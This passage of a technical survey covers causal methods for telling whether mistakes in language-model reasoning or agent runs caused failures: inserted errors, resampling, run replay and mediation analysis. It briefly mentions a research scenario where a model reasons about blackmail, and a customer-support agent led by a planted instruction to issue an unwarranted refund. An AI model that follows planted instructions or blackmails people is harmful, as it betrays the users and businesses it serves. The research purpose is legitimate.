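The table suggests that the kind of alteration matters, though that second figure makes it seem unimportant. On GSM8K a changed number did slightly less damage than a false statement, but on multistep arithmetic it did 46 points more. The regression could not separate the effect of the kind of alteration from that of difficulty, because its hardest level contained only changed numbers. Such shares also depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers include, and only 939 of the continuations came from the combination with the 64.5% rate.

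Changed numbers seem to cause wrong answers most often when the model needs the number. On two other BBH tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions, changed numbers propagated less often than false statements. The size of the change hardly mattered. In multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, and doubling it led to one 66.4% of the time.

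The best evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all had the same format and kinds of alteration. Errors propagated 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% of the time in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. But the comparison includes only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In a subject it mostly gets wrong, some of those answers will have been lucky or chosen by a narrow margin, so almost any disturbance could change them.

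These results make it risky to assume that an error in the written reasoning caused a wrong answer. A mistake in an easy problem may have no effect because the model can find the answer without the written step, while the same kind of mistake in a hard problem may determine the answer.

### Do early or late errors do more damage?

In Jia and Mu's experiment, later errors propagated less often. The rate was 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at half and 22.5% at three quarters. One reason is that an early error has more steps left to affect. Errors propagated 19.7% of the time with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more. But among responses with three or four steps remaining, the rates at the same three points were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, so the latest errors propagated slightly more often than the earliest.

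The mix of questions explains the reversal. A response with three or four steps remaining at the three-quarter mark has about 12 to 16 steps in total, whereas one with that many remaining at the one-quarter mark has only four or five. Responses in the late group must therefore be long, although Jia and Mu describe them as short. Longer responses tend to come from harder questions. In the late group, errors propagated 38.1% of the time on BBH and 4.8% on GSM8K. Comparing responses with the same number of steps remaining therefore controls for that number but introduces question difficulty as a confounder.

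Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report that late errors lower accuracy more than early ones. They altered correct solutions to GSM8K problems and had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B continue from the error. In four-step solutions, slightly changing a number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points at step two, 29.6 at step three and 51.7 at step four. In three-step solutions, swapping an operator for its inverse lowered it by 17.9 points at step two and 56.8 at step three. Because of this finding, they developed ASCoT, a correction method that checks later steps more strictly.

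They altered even the last step, whereas Jia and Mu stopped three quarters of the way through. The last step of a short arithmetic solution usually produces the answer, so changing it is close to changing the answer itself, and there is no later step in which the model might correct the error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the damage also doubled between steps two and three.

The two experiments also used different test questions. Only about 85 of the roughly 5,900 wrong answers in Jia and Mu's data came from GSM8K, so their position results are almost entirely about MMLU and BBH. Their finding could hold on those two benchmarks even if late errors do more harm in school arithmetic.

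*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) points more specifically to the format of the chain of thought as the explanation. Its experiment combined correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong final answer line. An 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly 98.7% of the time when corrupted reasoning ended in the correct answer line, but only 35.3% of the time when correct reasoning ended in a wrong one. Late corruption did more damage than early corruption in GSM8K chains that ended with an explicit answer, but less in chains without one.

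*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* fits this explanation, although the errors were in the first step, because that step already contained an answer and the alteration changed it. An error probably does the most damage when it changes something the model will use again, such as a premise for many later steps or a number it will copy out at the end. Researchers could test this by altering the same solutions at every position, with and without the statements of the answer.

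The ASCoT figures are uncertain. An appendix gives drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points when a number is changed at steps two, three and four, which would mean that position barely matters. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also used Qwen's average accuracy on problems of the same length as the baseline, instead of rerunning the unaltered solutions. Since they altered only correct solutions, the true drops may be a few points larger, but that would apply at every position.

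### Spoiling right answers and repairing wrong ones

These experiments started from right answers and tried to make them wrong. The claim that errors explain a model's failures is about wrong answers, so the more relevant experiment is to correct a step and see whether the answer becomes right.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested both changes on 12 models. They chose four tasks in which the model first fills in an intermediate structure and a fixed rule then determines the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry student's work by ticking items on a checklist, and the grade is the number of ticks. In another, it predicts what a short program returns by first tracing the value of each variable. The other two tasks are checking a claim against a list of questions and checking a statement against a table.

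The researchers put an error into the model's structure if it was right and replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. The model then answered again, and they checked whether its answer matched the new structure. In one case, the checklist had seven ticks and the model gave a grade of 7. After the researchers removed a tick, the model gave a 6.

Most models followed the inserted errors more often than the corrections. The difference was clearest in grading and table-checking and weakest in claim-checking. Somov and colleagues plot the two rates without tabulating them, so the size of the difference is hard to determine. Some of it may arise because a model receives a correction only on questions where it got the structure wrong, and those questions are probably harder. A correction may also change more entries than an inserted error does.

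Many of the failures were calculation errors. When the models could pass the structure to a program that computed the answer, most of them followed the edits almost as reliably as they had followed their own structures. On the program task, the original answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own traces 74% of the time, but it followed only 17% of the edited ones. Calculation errors don't explain this difference. The model could probably work out the result from the code and had little need for the trace, much as Gemma could do easy arithmetic without its written steps.

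### Why the harm does not measure the benefit

Even without any quirks in how models respond to edits, spoiling an answer is easier than repairing one. Suppose a question takes four steps, the model gets each right 80% of the time independently, and the answer is right only if all four are. One inserted error spoils every right answer. Correcting one error repairs a wrong answer only if it was the only error, and the share of wrong answers with exactly one is

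$$\frac{4 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^3}{1 - 0.8^4} \approx 69\%$$

If the model gets each step right only 60% of the time, the share falls to 40%. Inserting an error still makes every right answer wrong, so the gap between the harm from inserting errors and the benefit from correcting them grows as the task gets harder.

Pearl has names for the two quantities. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an error would have spoiled the answer in a case where the model made no error and was right. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the answer would have been right without the error in a case where the model made it and was wrong. In the notation used earlier, where $Y(1)$ is the result with the misreading and $Y(0)$ the result without it, they are

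$$P\bigl(Y(1)=0 \mid \text{read correctly, right}\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad P\bigl(Y(0)=1 \mid \text{misread, wrong}\bigr)$$

Suppose the researcher writes a misreading into the invented model's 150 right answers to negated questions, and 135 of them become wrong. The probability of sufficiency is 90%, but misreading may explain a smaller share of the model's 150 wrong answers. A correct restatement raised accuracy on all 300 negated questions from 50% to 80%, so if it made no right answers wrong, it repaired 90 of the 150 wrong ones. The probability of necessity is then 60%, assuming the model had misread all 150. The other 60 questions may involve facts the model doesn't know.

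Natural errors also differ from inserted ones in that their cause can remain after the error is corrected. A model that has misread a question may misread it again two lines after someone corrects it. An inserted error has no such cause, so the model may detect and discard it more easily. Insertion can therefore understate the harm of natural errors, even though it tends to overstate the benefit of removing them.

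Experiments that repair natural errors need their own control, and it should be continuations from the same point with the error left in. If a model samples its words at random, some wrong answers will become right on a second attempt without any correction. Bogdan and colleagues chose questions that their model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time. If a researcher corrected a step in each wrong response to questions like these and counted the right answers that followed, many of them would have appeared in a plain rerun too.

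Models increasingly receive text they didn't write, such as search results, tool output or notes from another agent, and some of it is wrong. Insertion tests do directly measure how much harm such errors cause.

### Letting the model write the alternative

A researcher can avoid inserting text the model didn't write by comparing different continuations that the model generates itself. Bogdan and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics questions, using one right and one wrong response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. The researchers resampled 100 times from the start of each sentence, kept the continuations whose first sentence had a clearly different meaning from the original, and compared their final answers with those of continuations that included the original sentence.

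The *counterfactual importance* of sentence $S$ is the divergence between the two distributions of answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

where $A$ is the answer after $S$, $A'$ is the answer after a replacement $T$, and $T \not\approx S$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The measure shows how much the answers change, but not whether they get better or worse, so the researchers also tracked accuracy.

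Sentences where the model made a plan or expressed doubt were more important than those where it calculated, although calculations had seemed most important when judged by forced answers. Deleting a calculation probably has less effect because the calculation often follows from an earlier plan, so the model still does it in some form. In the binary-digit example, the decision to convert to decimal mattered more than the arithmetic that followed.

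The same method can test a natural error. Suppose the researcher takes a wrong response to the question about eggs and resamples from just before the misreading. In 60 of 100 continuations, the invented model misreads the question again, and 6 of those end in the right answer. In the other 40, it reads the question correctly, and 34 end in the right answer. So on this question, reading the "not" raises accuracy from 10% to 85%.

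This comparison is much like a randomised trial. All 100 continuations start from the same text, and only the random choice of words determines which contain the misreading, so nothing about the question can make the misreading and the wrong answer occur together. But the sentences may differ in more than their reading of the "not". If the correct restatements are also more careful or more detailed, that may account for some of the 75 points.

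Deleted content can also return later in the response. In their blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues had to exclude continuations in which the deleted idea reappeared before planning sentences stood out from the others. A misreading could likewise return a few lines after the model has read the question correctly, and a researcher who checked only the replaced line would then underestimate the misreading's effect.

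Artificial edits may be less of a problem in mathematics than in decisions such as whether to blackmail someone. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into the blackmail reasoning, the model carried on as if nothing had changed 24.5% of the time. In mathematics problems, it did so 9.2% of the time with handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the time with sentences it had generated itself. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. If so, the artificial wording of Jia and Mu's edits may have affected their arithmetic results less than their results on other tasks.

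Resampling works only when the model sometimes makes the error and sometimes doesn't. If a model misread a question in 99 of 100 continuations, researchers would have only one example of the correct reading. Researchers often most want to explain the errors a model makes almost every time, and for those they still have to write the correction themselves.

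## Did an earlier mistake cause an agent's later failure?

An agent's mistake can affect later steps in two ways. It stays in the *history*, the record of messages, actions and results that the model reads before each step, and it may change files or other parts of the agent's environment. Suppose a user asks the invented model, working as an agent, to archive the files that are not drafts. The model overlooks the "not", archives the drafts, and twenty steps later writes a report from the wrong files. The misreading may have caused the bad report because the files were in the wrong place, or because the model kept reading its wrong summary of the request. The report may also have gone wrong for an unrelated reason.

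### What a transcript can't show

Developers often look for the cause of a failed run by reading its transcript, or having a language model read it, and blaming one step. The transcript doesn't show whether the run would have failed anyway if that step had gone differently, and the same mistake may be just as common in runs that succeed.

The most noticeable step can also be the wrong one to blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the request, issues the refund and sends the customer a courteous reply. Issuing the refund is the harmful action, but the agent decided on it one step earlier. On Who&When, a benchmark for finding the decisive step in failed runs, the best language-model judge identified that step only about 14% of the time.

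Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that researchers often define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, but then ask a judge to guess which step that is. Testing whether a step meets this definition would mean correcting it and continuing the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a run partway through and continued the same agent, and the other found three. These counts are rough, because the models worked from summaries of papers the two researchers happened to have read.

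### Restoring a run and changing its history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should:

1. restore the run at a chosen step, including files, running processes and the source of random numbers;
2. change only the part of the history that the explanation names;
3. let the same agent continue;
4. compare the result with continuations from the same state under the original history.

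If $x_t$ is the restored state at step $t$, $h_t$ the original history and $h_t'$ the altered one, the effect is

$$P(\text{success} \mid x_t, h_t') - P(\text{success} \mid x_t, h_t)$$

This extends resampling within one chain of thought to runs where the model also acts on an environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of change.

| Change to the history | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Correct the errors in it | Whether seeing them lowers later performance |
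| Attribute the same text to another source | Whether it matters who seems to have made the error |
| Substitute harmless text of the same length | Whether the length of the history does the harm |
| Insert an error that did not occur | Whether seeing such an error is enough to do harm |

Researchers have tried all four, though mostly in settings with no environment to restore.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

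Even if a model's mistakes are independent, it will fail more often on longer tasks. A model that is 95% accurate at every step has a 46% chance of completing 15 steps without an error. A higher failure rate on longer tasks is therefore no evidence that early mistakes cause later ones.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of individual steps instead. At each step, they gave a model a word, and the model had to look up the word's number in a list and add it to a running total. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number, even if the previous total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the task went on.

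The growing length of the conversation or the wrong answers in it could have caused the later failure. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers with a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length did reduce their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted errors, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models. The conversation had the same number of turns each time, so the errors must have caused this drop.

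The exception was a group of Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't affect accuracy. An agent that has to build on its earlier results may be less able to ignore errors in them.

### Length or content?

A longer history also contains more events, so researchers need to vary its content while keeping its length fixed. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play up to 500 rounds of games that reward mutual cooperation. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more past rounds. In a game about trust, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 9.5% when it saw the last 80.

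Liu and colleagues then kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of both players cooperating. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that this raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%, with smaller gains for weaker models. A long history therefore doesn't reduce cooperation by itself. But the invented records may themselves encourage a model to cooperate, so the gain probably overstates the harm done by the original records.

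### Does it matter whose mistake it was?

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a false claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also presented the same claim as a user message, a tool output or a stored memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. In ten combinations, at least one of these sources significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the claim 17% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning and 70% when it also appeared as a stored memory.

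These versions include an extra copy of the claim, which could draw attention to it regardless of its source. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised the rate by 7 points, while setting the copy apart with brackets or a meaningless tag raised it by 17 to 23 points. A little under half of the 53-point gain may therefore have come from separating the claim from the surrounding text.

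It is less clear whether the source affects the final answer. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and final accuracy didn't change significantly, though with 30 tasks the test could have missed a difference of 17 points. But in a separate test on problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, the model adopted the false claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. The tests used different tasks and prompts, which may explain the discrepancy.

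### Why agents repeat a call that failed

Agents sometimes call a tool, get an error message and make exactly the same call again. One explanation is that the model doesn't understand the message. Another is that the failed call is now in its history, and language models tend to repeat text they have just seen.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated these explanations in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The history contained either no attempt, the failed call with an error message, or the same call with a neutral acknowledgement. If $a$ is the failed call, the change in its log-probability splits into two parts:

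$$\log\frac{P(a \mid \text{error})}{P(a \mid \text{no attempt})} = \log\frac{P(a \mid \text{neutral})}{P(a \mid \text{no attempt})} + \log\frac{P(a \mid \text{error})}{P(a \mid \text{neutral})}$$

The first part on the right is the effect of having the call's wording in the history, and the second is the effect of the information that the call failed.

The probability of choosing the failed call from four candidates rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the error message. The wording of the error message accounted for 83% of the increase in log-probability. Learning that the call had failed made repetition slightly more likely in office tasks and slightly less likely in program repair. Padding the neutral message to the length of the error message left the effect of the wording largely intact. The effect was much smaller when the history recorded the failure of a similar call instead.

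Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, with the model always choosing the most probable next word. Of its failed actions, 31% were exact repeats of earlier ones. Deleting each failed attempt from the history raised this to 80%, because deletion restored the text that had led to the failed call, and the model wrote the same call again. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong instead lowered the rate from 31% to 16%.

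Preventing the model from writing the same failed call twice cut repeats to 8%, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks, the same as before. Repeated calls were conspicuous in the failed runs, but removing most of them made none of those runs succeed. Much larger models may behave differently.

### When the mistake damages the environment

All of these experiments concern what the agent sees. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, studied the damage that mistakes leave behind. They collected 100 chains of related bugs from real Python projects, 304 bugs in all, and had seven models fix them in order under three conditions:

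- the code already contained the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs;
- the code contained whatever the agent had done to the earlier bugs, but the agent began each bug with a new conversation;
- the code contained the agent's own changes and the agent kept its conversation history.

On average, the models fixed 58.9% of bugs in the first condition, 36.5% in the second and 36.9% in the third. The second condition used a new conversation, so the 22-point drop must have come through the code. Restoring the conversation in the third condition made almost no difference on average, though it may have brought back useful information as well as old mistakes. GPT-5.5 did benefit from the restored conversation, as its results for chains of three bugs show.

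| GPT-5.5, share of bugs fixed | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent's own earlier changes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Own changes and conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

The three conditions give nearly the same result on the first bug, as expected, because the agent has not changed anything yet. Later bugs weren't inherently harder, since GPT-5.5 fixed more of them when the earlier fixes were correct.

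Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model fixed the bug when it started from the developers' code. Some of these fixes could be lucky second attempts, but luck would also lead the model to fix some bugs only in its own version of the code. The average success rates, which reflect both kinds of case, imply that starting from the model's own code lowered success by a net 32 points or so, against a failure rate of about 67%. That is also roughly half, so luck probably explains little.

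The 22-point drop may be larger than it would be for bugs in general. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. This excluded many bugs that are too hard to fix under any condition and so couldn't show a drop.

The agents' earlier changes may also not always have been mistakes. Where the researchers could trace a later failure to a single file, the earlier fix had left something out about nine times as often as it had changed too much. Some of the developers' fixes included improvements that weren't requested in the bug report, so an agent that made only the requested changes could leave the code unready for the next bug without having made an error.

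When a mistake has damaged the environment, correcting only the history makes the two inconsistent. The invented agent's history would record that it had archived the right files, while the drafts were still in the archive. Its behaviour then may reveal little about what would have happened without the mistake. To estimate the mistake's whole effect, the researcher has to restore the run to a point before the mistake, or correct both the history and the files.

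### Scoring every step

The designs so far test a cause the researcher already suspects. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* searches for the cause by testing each step in turn. The program can have the same model choose a step again, force a different action, replace the result of an action, edit the history or switch to another model. The basic score uses the first of these methods. The program keeps all earlier actions fixed, has the model choose again at the step being tested, continues the run many times and records how often the failure still occurs.

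The effect of redrawing one step is hard to isolate because the model also chooses again at every later step. Suppose the support agent decides to give the refund in 30% of runs, whatever it finds when it looks up the order. Redrawing the lookup lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, because the agent then makes the refund decision again. Redrawing only the decision also lowers it to 30%, so both steps appear equally responsible even though the lookup made no difference.

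Shah deals with this by choosing the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which here is the decision. That rule depends on the number of reruns. If the agent occasionally stops just before issuing the refund, enough reruns would make that rare hesitation detectable and shift the blame to the refund call. Another option is to measure how much each step changes the chance of failure. If $F_k$ is the failure rate when the first $k$ steps stay as they were and the model redraws the rest, step $k$ contributes

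$$F_k - F_{k-1}$$

The lookup then contributes nothing and the decision 70 points.

This doesn't solve the problem of steps that cause a failure only together. In one of Shah's tests, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the published figures imply that each does so 30% of the time. The chance of failure is 9% before either step, 30% after the first goes wrong and 100% after the second does, so the first step is credited with 21 points and the second with 70. Shah uses Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over the possible orders, and gets 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the 91 points. But the calculation holds later actions fixed while redrawing earlier ones, and in a real run the later ones might no longer make sense. Shah validated the scores only on small artificial models with known causes.

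*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether correcting a step in a failed run makes the run succeed. A language model proposes three replacements for the step, which scores 1 if any of them leads to success. This method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks. The rate ranged from 21.9% on difficult web searches to 52.4% on school arithmetic.

CausalFlow ran the rest of the task after each replacement only on the programming benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted the outcome. On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while a simpler method in which the model criticised and revised its whole answer repaired 80.3%, though with larger edits.

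A score of 1 is also weak evidence that the original step caused the failure. The replacement may add a hint that makes up for a mistake elsewhere, and with three attempts, one is more likely to succeed by chance. If redrawing a harmless step led to success 30% of the time, at least one of three redraws would succeed about 66% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues would need to compare their corrections with ordinary redraws of the same step to learn how many repairs depended on the correction.

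### Does the restored run match the original?

All of these methods depend on restoring or reconstructing the run accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this using 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They restored exact copies of each state and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed script replaced the model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of them when it was 20%.

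The saved states did not include the position in the stream of random numbers that determined which calls failed. The restored copies therefore started from the beginning of the stream, although the original run had already used some of those numbers. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates.

Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same saved state always matched, because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grade never differed either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. No model took part, so it is unknown whether such differences would change a model's decisions.

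A replay doesn't always have to match the original run exactly. If a researcher wants to estimate how often correcting a history prevents failure, the restored environment must produce tool failures with the same probabilities as the original, but they don't have to occur at the same moments. A claim that one particular run would have succeeded without its mistake requires a replay that reproduces that run when nothing has been changed.

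Reproducing a run exactly may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent one such model identical requests with the same random seed, none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 of its responses. Even when a run can't be reproduced exactly, researchers can estimate how much a mistake raises the chance of failure by continuing the run many times with the mistake and many times without it.

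## How much of an effect passes through the error?

Replaying a run can show whether a mistake changed the outcome. Often researchers also know what caused the mistake and want to measure how much of that cause's effect on the outcome passed through it. In the invented example, negation makes the model answer wrongly more often, and misreading is the suspected reason. If so, misreading is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. The *indirect* effect is the part that passes through the mediator, and the *direct* effect is the rest. Negation could have a direct effect if the model were worse at recalling which animals lack a property than which have it, even when it read the question correctly.

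Suppose the researcher writes a plain version of each of the 300 negated questions that doesn't give away the answer the way "live young" did. The model gets 50% of the negated questions wrong and 30% of the plain versions, the same error rate as on the matched questions. The researcher also checks how the model understood each question.

| Wording | Share misread | Error rate when read correctly | Error rate when misread | Overall error rate |
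|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 28% | 48% | 30% |
| Negated | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The earlier calculation of necessity assumed that the model had misread all 150 negated questions it got wrong. By these figures, it misread 105 and read the other 45 correctly. When the model reads negated questions correctly by itself, it gets 70% of them right, compared with 80% when the researcher writes a correct restatement into its chain of thought. The restatement therefore probably does more than correct misreadings.

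### Total, direct and indirect effects

Assume for now that the error rates in the table are those that would result if someone set both the wording and the reading. Let $x$ be 1 for the negated wording and 0 for the plain one. $M(x)$ is 1 if the model would misread the question under wording $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ is 1 if it would answer wrongly under wording $x$ and reading $m$. (Earlier, $Y$ was 1 for a right answer, but here it is easier to count wrong ones.) With $E$ for the average over questions, the *total effect* of negation is

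$$TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))] = 0.50 - 0.30 = 0.20$$

The *controlled direct effect* is the difference the wording would make if every question had the same reading $m$:

$$CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] - E[Y(0, m)]$$

The effect of negation is 0.02 if the model reads every question correctly and 0.22 if it misreads every question. Negation therefore does much more harm when the model misreads the question, which statisticians call an *interaction*. One reason might be that misreading a negated question often reverses its meaning, while many misreadings of a plain question are harmless.

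The *natural direct effect* is what happens when the wording changes but each question keeps the reading it would have had in its plain version:

$$NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0, M(0))] = (0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.70) - 0.30 = 0.04$$

For the *natural indirect effect*, the wording stays plain but each question gets the reading it would have had if negated:

$$NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))] = (0.5 \times 0.28 + 0.5 \times 0.48) - 0.30 = 0.08$$

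$Y(0, M(1))$ is a *nested counterfactual* because it combines one wording with the reading that the other wording would have produced. The indirect effect has no controlled version, since fixing the reading at some value still lets the wording affect the behaviour directly.

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural direct effect to a 1992 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect. It gives the example of the fraction of quitting smoking's effect on heart attacks that does not pass through high blood pressure. Pearl renamed the quantity "natural" in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) and gave conditions for estimating it.

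### Why 40%, 80% and 90% are all correct

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.12, although the total effect is 0.20. Pearl describes a drug that works only when aspirin is present, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. Giving the drug without aspirin does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, and the treatment's whole effect comes from the combination.

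The missing 0.08 in the invented example also comes from a combination, because negation both causes more misreading and makes each misreading more harmful. Whether it counts as indirect depends on which wording stays fixed while the reading changes. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, write the total effect as an indirect effect under one condition plus a direct effect under the other. With the negated wording fixed, the indirect effect is

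$$E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.50 - 0.34 = 0.16$$

Statisticians call this the *total indirect effect*. Adding the natural direct effect of 0.04 gives 0.20. The 0.08 calculated with the plain wording fixed is the *pure indirect effect*, and its corresponding direct effect is 0.12.

One could also prevent misreading altogether, which would reduce the difference between the wordings from 0.20 to 0.02, the controlled direct effect. *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of a book by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, lists this reduction among the standard measures as the *portion eliminated*.

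| Question about the invented model | Measure | Size | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many more errors would it make on plain questions if it misread them as often as negated ones? | Pure indirect effect | 0.08 | 40% |
| How many fewer errors would it make on negated questions if it misread them only as often as plain ones? | Total indirect effect | 0.16 | 80% |
| How much smaller would the gap between the wordings be if it never misread either? | Portion eliminated | 0.18 | 90% |

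All three shares come from the same facts about the model. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* sets out a decomposition into four parts that makes the connection clear. Let $D = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$ be the extra harm when negation and misreading occur together, which here averages $0.70 - 0.30 - 0.48 + 0.28 = 0.20$. The total effect is then the sum of:

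- the controlled direct effect with correct reading, $E[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)] = 0.02$;
- the *reference interaction*, $E[D \times M(0)] = 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.02$, which comes from questions that the model would misread even in plain wording;
- the *mediated interaction*, $E[D \times (M(1) - M(0))] = 0.20 \times 0.40 = 0.08$, which comes from the additional misreading that negation causes;
- the pure indirect effect, 0.08.

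The 40% figure counts only the last part. Adding the mediated interaction gives 80%, and adding the reference interaction as well gives 90%. Medical researchers often use "percentage mediated" to mean the 80% figure, as *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* defines it. If a paper gives only a percentage, readers can't tell which of the three it is.

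The choice of measure should depend on the decision it will inform. Pearl calls controlled effects "prescriptive" because they predict what happens when someone sets the mediator to a chosen value, and natural effects "descriptive" because they attribute an effect to the paths by which it normally arises. A developer who could train the model to read negated questions as reliably as plain ones would want the total indirect effect. If the training prevented all misreading, the portion eliminated would give the change in the gap between wordings.

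Preventing all misreading would lower the error rate on the 300 negated questions from 50% to 30%, which would add 6 points to the score on the whole test. Neither of the earlier figures measures this gain. The reduction of 0.20 is larger than the portion eliminated because preventing misreading would also lower the error rate on the plain versions, by 0.02.

### Randomising the wording does not randomise the reading

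These calculations treat the questions that the model misread as if someone had chosen them at random. In general, they estimate a nested counterfactual from observed data with what statisticians call the mediation formula:

$$E[Y(x, M(x'))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid X = x, M = m]\; P(M = m \mid X = x')$$

Imai and colleagues proved that this formula is correct under an assumption called *sequential ignorability*, which has two parts:

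$$\{Y(x', m), M(x)\} \perp X \mid C \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y(x', m) \perp M(x) \mid X = x, C$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and $C$ stands for features of the question that the researcher measured beforehand, such as its length. If there are any, the researcher applies the formula to each group of similar questions and averages the results. Every group must also include both readings under each wording.

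In the invented study, the model answers both versions of every question, so the wording can't be related to difficulty and the first part is satisfied. The second part concerns questions with the same wording and measured features. It requires that the ones the model misreads would be no harder to answer than the others if the model read them all the same way. This may not hold, because the researcher doesn't control which questions the model misreads, and they may be mostly the obscure or convoluted ones.

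Imai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment on 136 students, who watched one of two randomly assigned news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order report attached more importance to order and were less tolerant of the Klan, although the difference in tolerance was not statistically significant. The experimenters thought that the greater concern for order had reduced tolerance, but they had randomised only the news reports. Conservative students may have cared more about order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, so a simple comparison of students' attitudes could understate how much a concern for order reduces tolerance.

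If the negated wording itself changes the confounder, we need a further assumption to identify the natural effects, even after measuring the confounder and adjusting for it. For example, negation might make the model write a shorter chain of thought, which could lead to both more misreading and more mistakes about the facts.

### What even a perfect experiment would leave open

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists Pearl's version of the assumptions. Three rule out unmeasured confounders between wording and answer, wording and reading, and reading and answer. The fourth, *cross-world independence*, is that the answer under one wording with the reading held fixed, $Y(1, m)$, is independent of the reading the question would have had under the other wording, $M(0)$.

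Suppose the invented model always picks its most probable next word, so that it reads each question in one fixed way under each wording. Of the 300 questions, it misreads 30 under both wordings, 120 only when they are negated, and 150 under neither. Suppose also that a perfect experiment has shown that misreading raises the error rate on negated questions by an average of 40 percentage points, and that the average is the same for the 150 questions the model misreads when they are negated.

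The total indirect effect depends only on the 120 questions whose reading changes with the wording. If misreading makes no difference on the other 30, because the model would answer them wrongly anyway, it must add 50 points to the rate of wrong answers on the 120 to average 40 over all 150. The total indirect effect is then 0.20, or 100% of the total effect. If misreading instead turns a right answer into a wrong one on all 30, it adds only 25 points on the 120, and the total indirect effect is 0.10, or 50%. The experiment is compatible with either figure. The calculation that gave 80% assumes that misreading does the same average harm in both groups.

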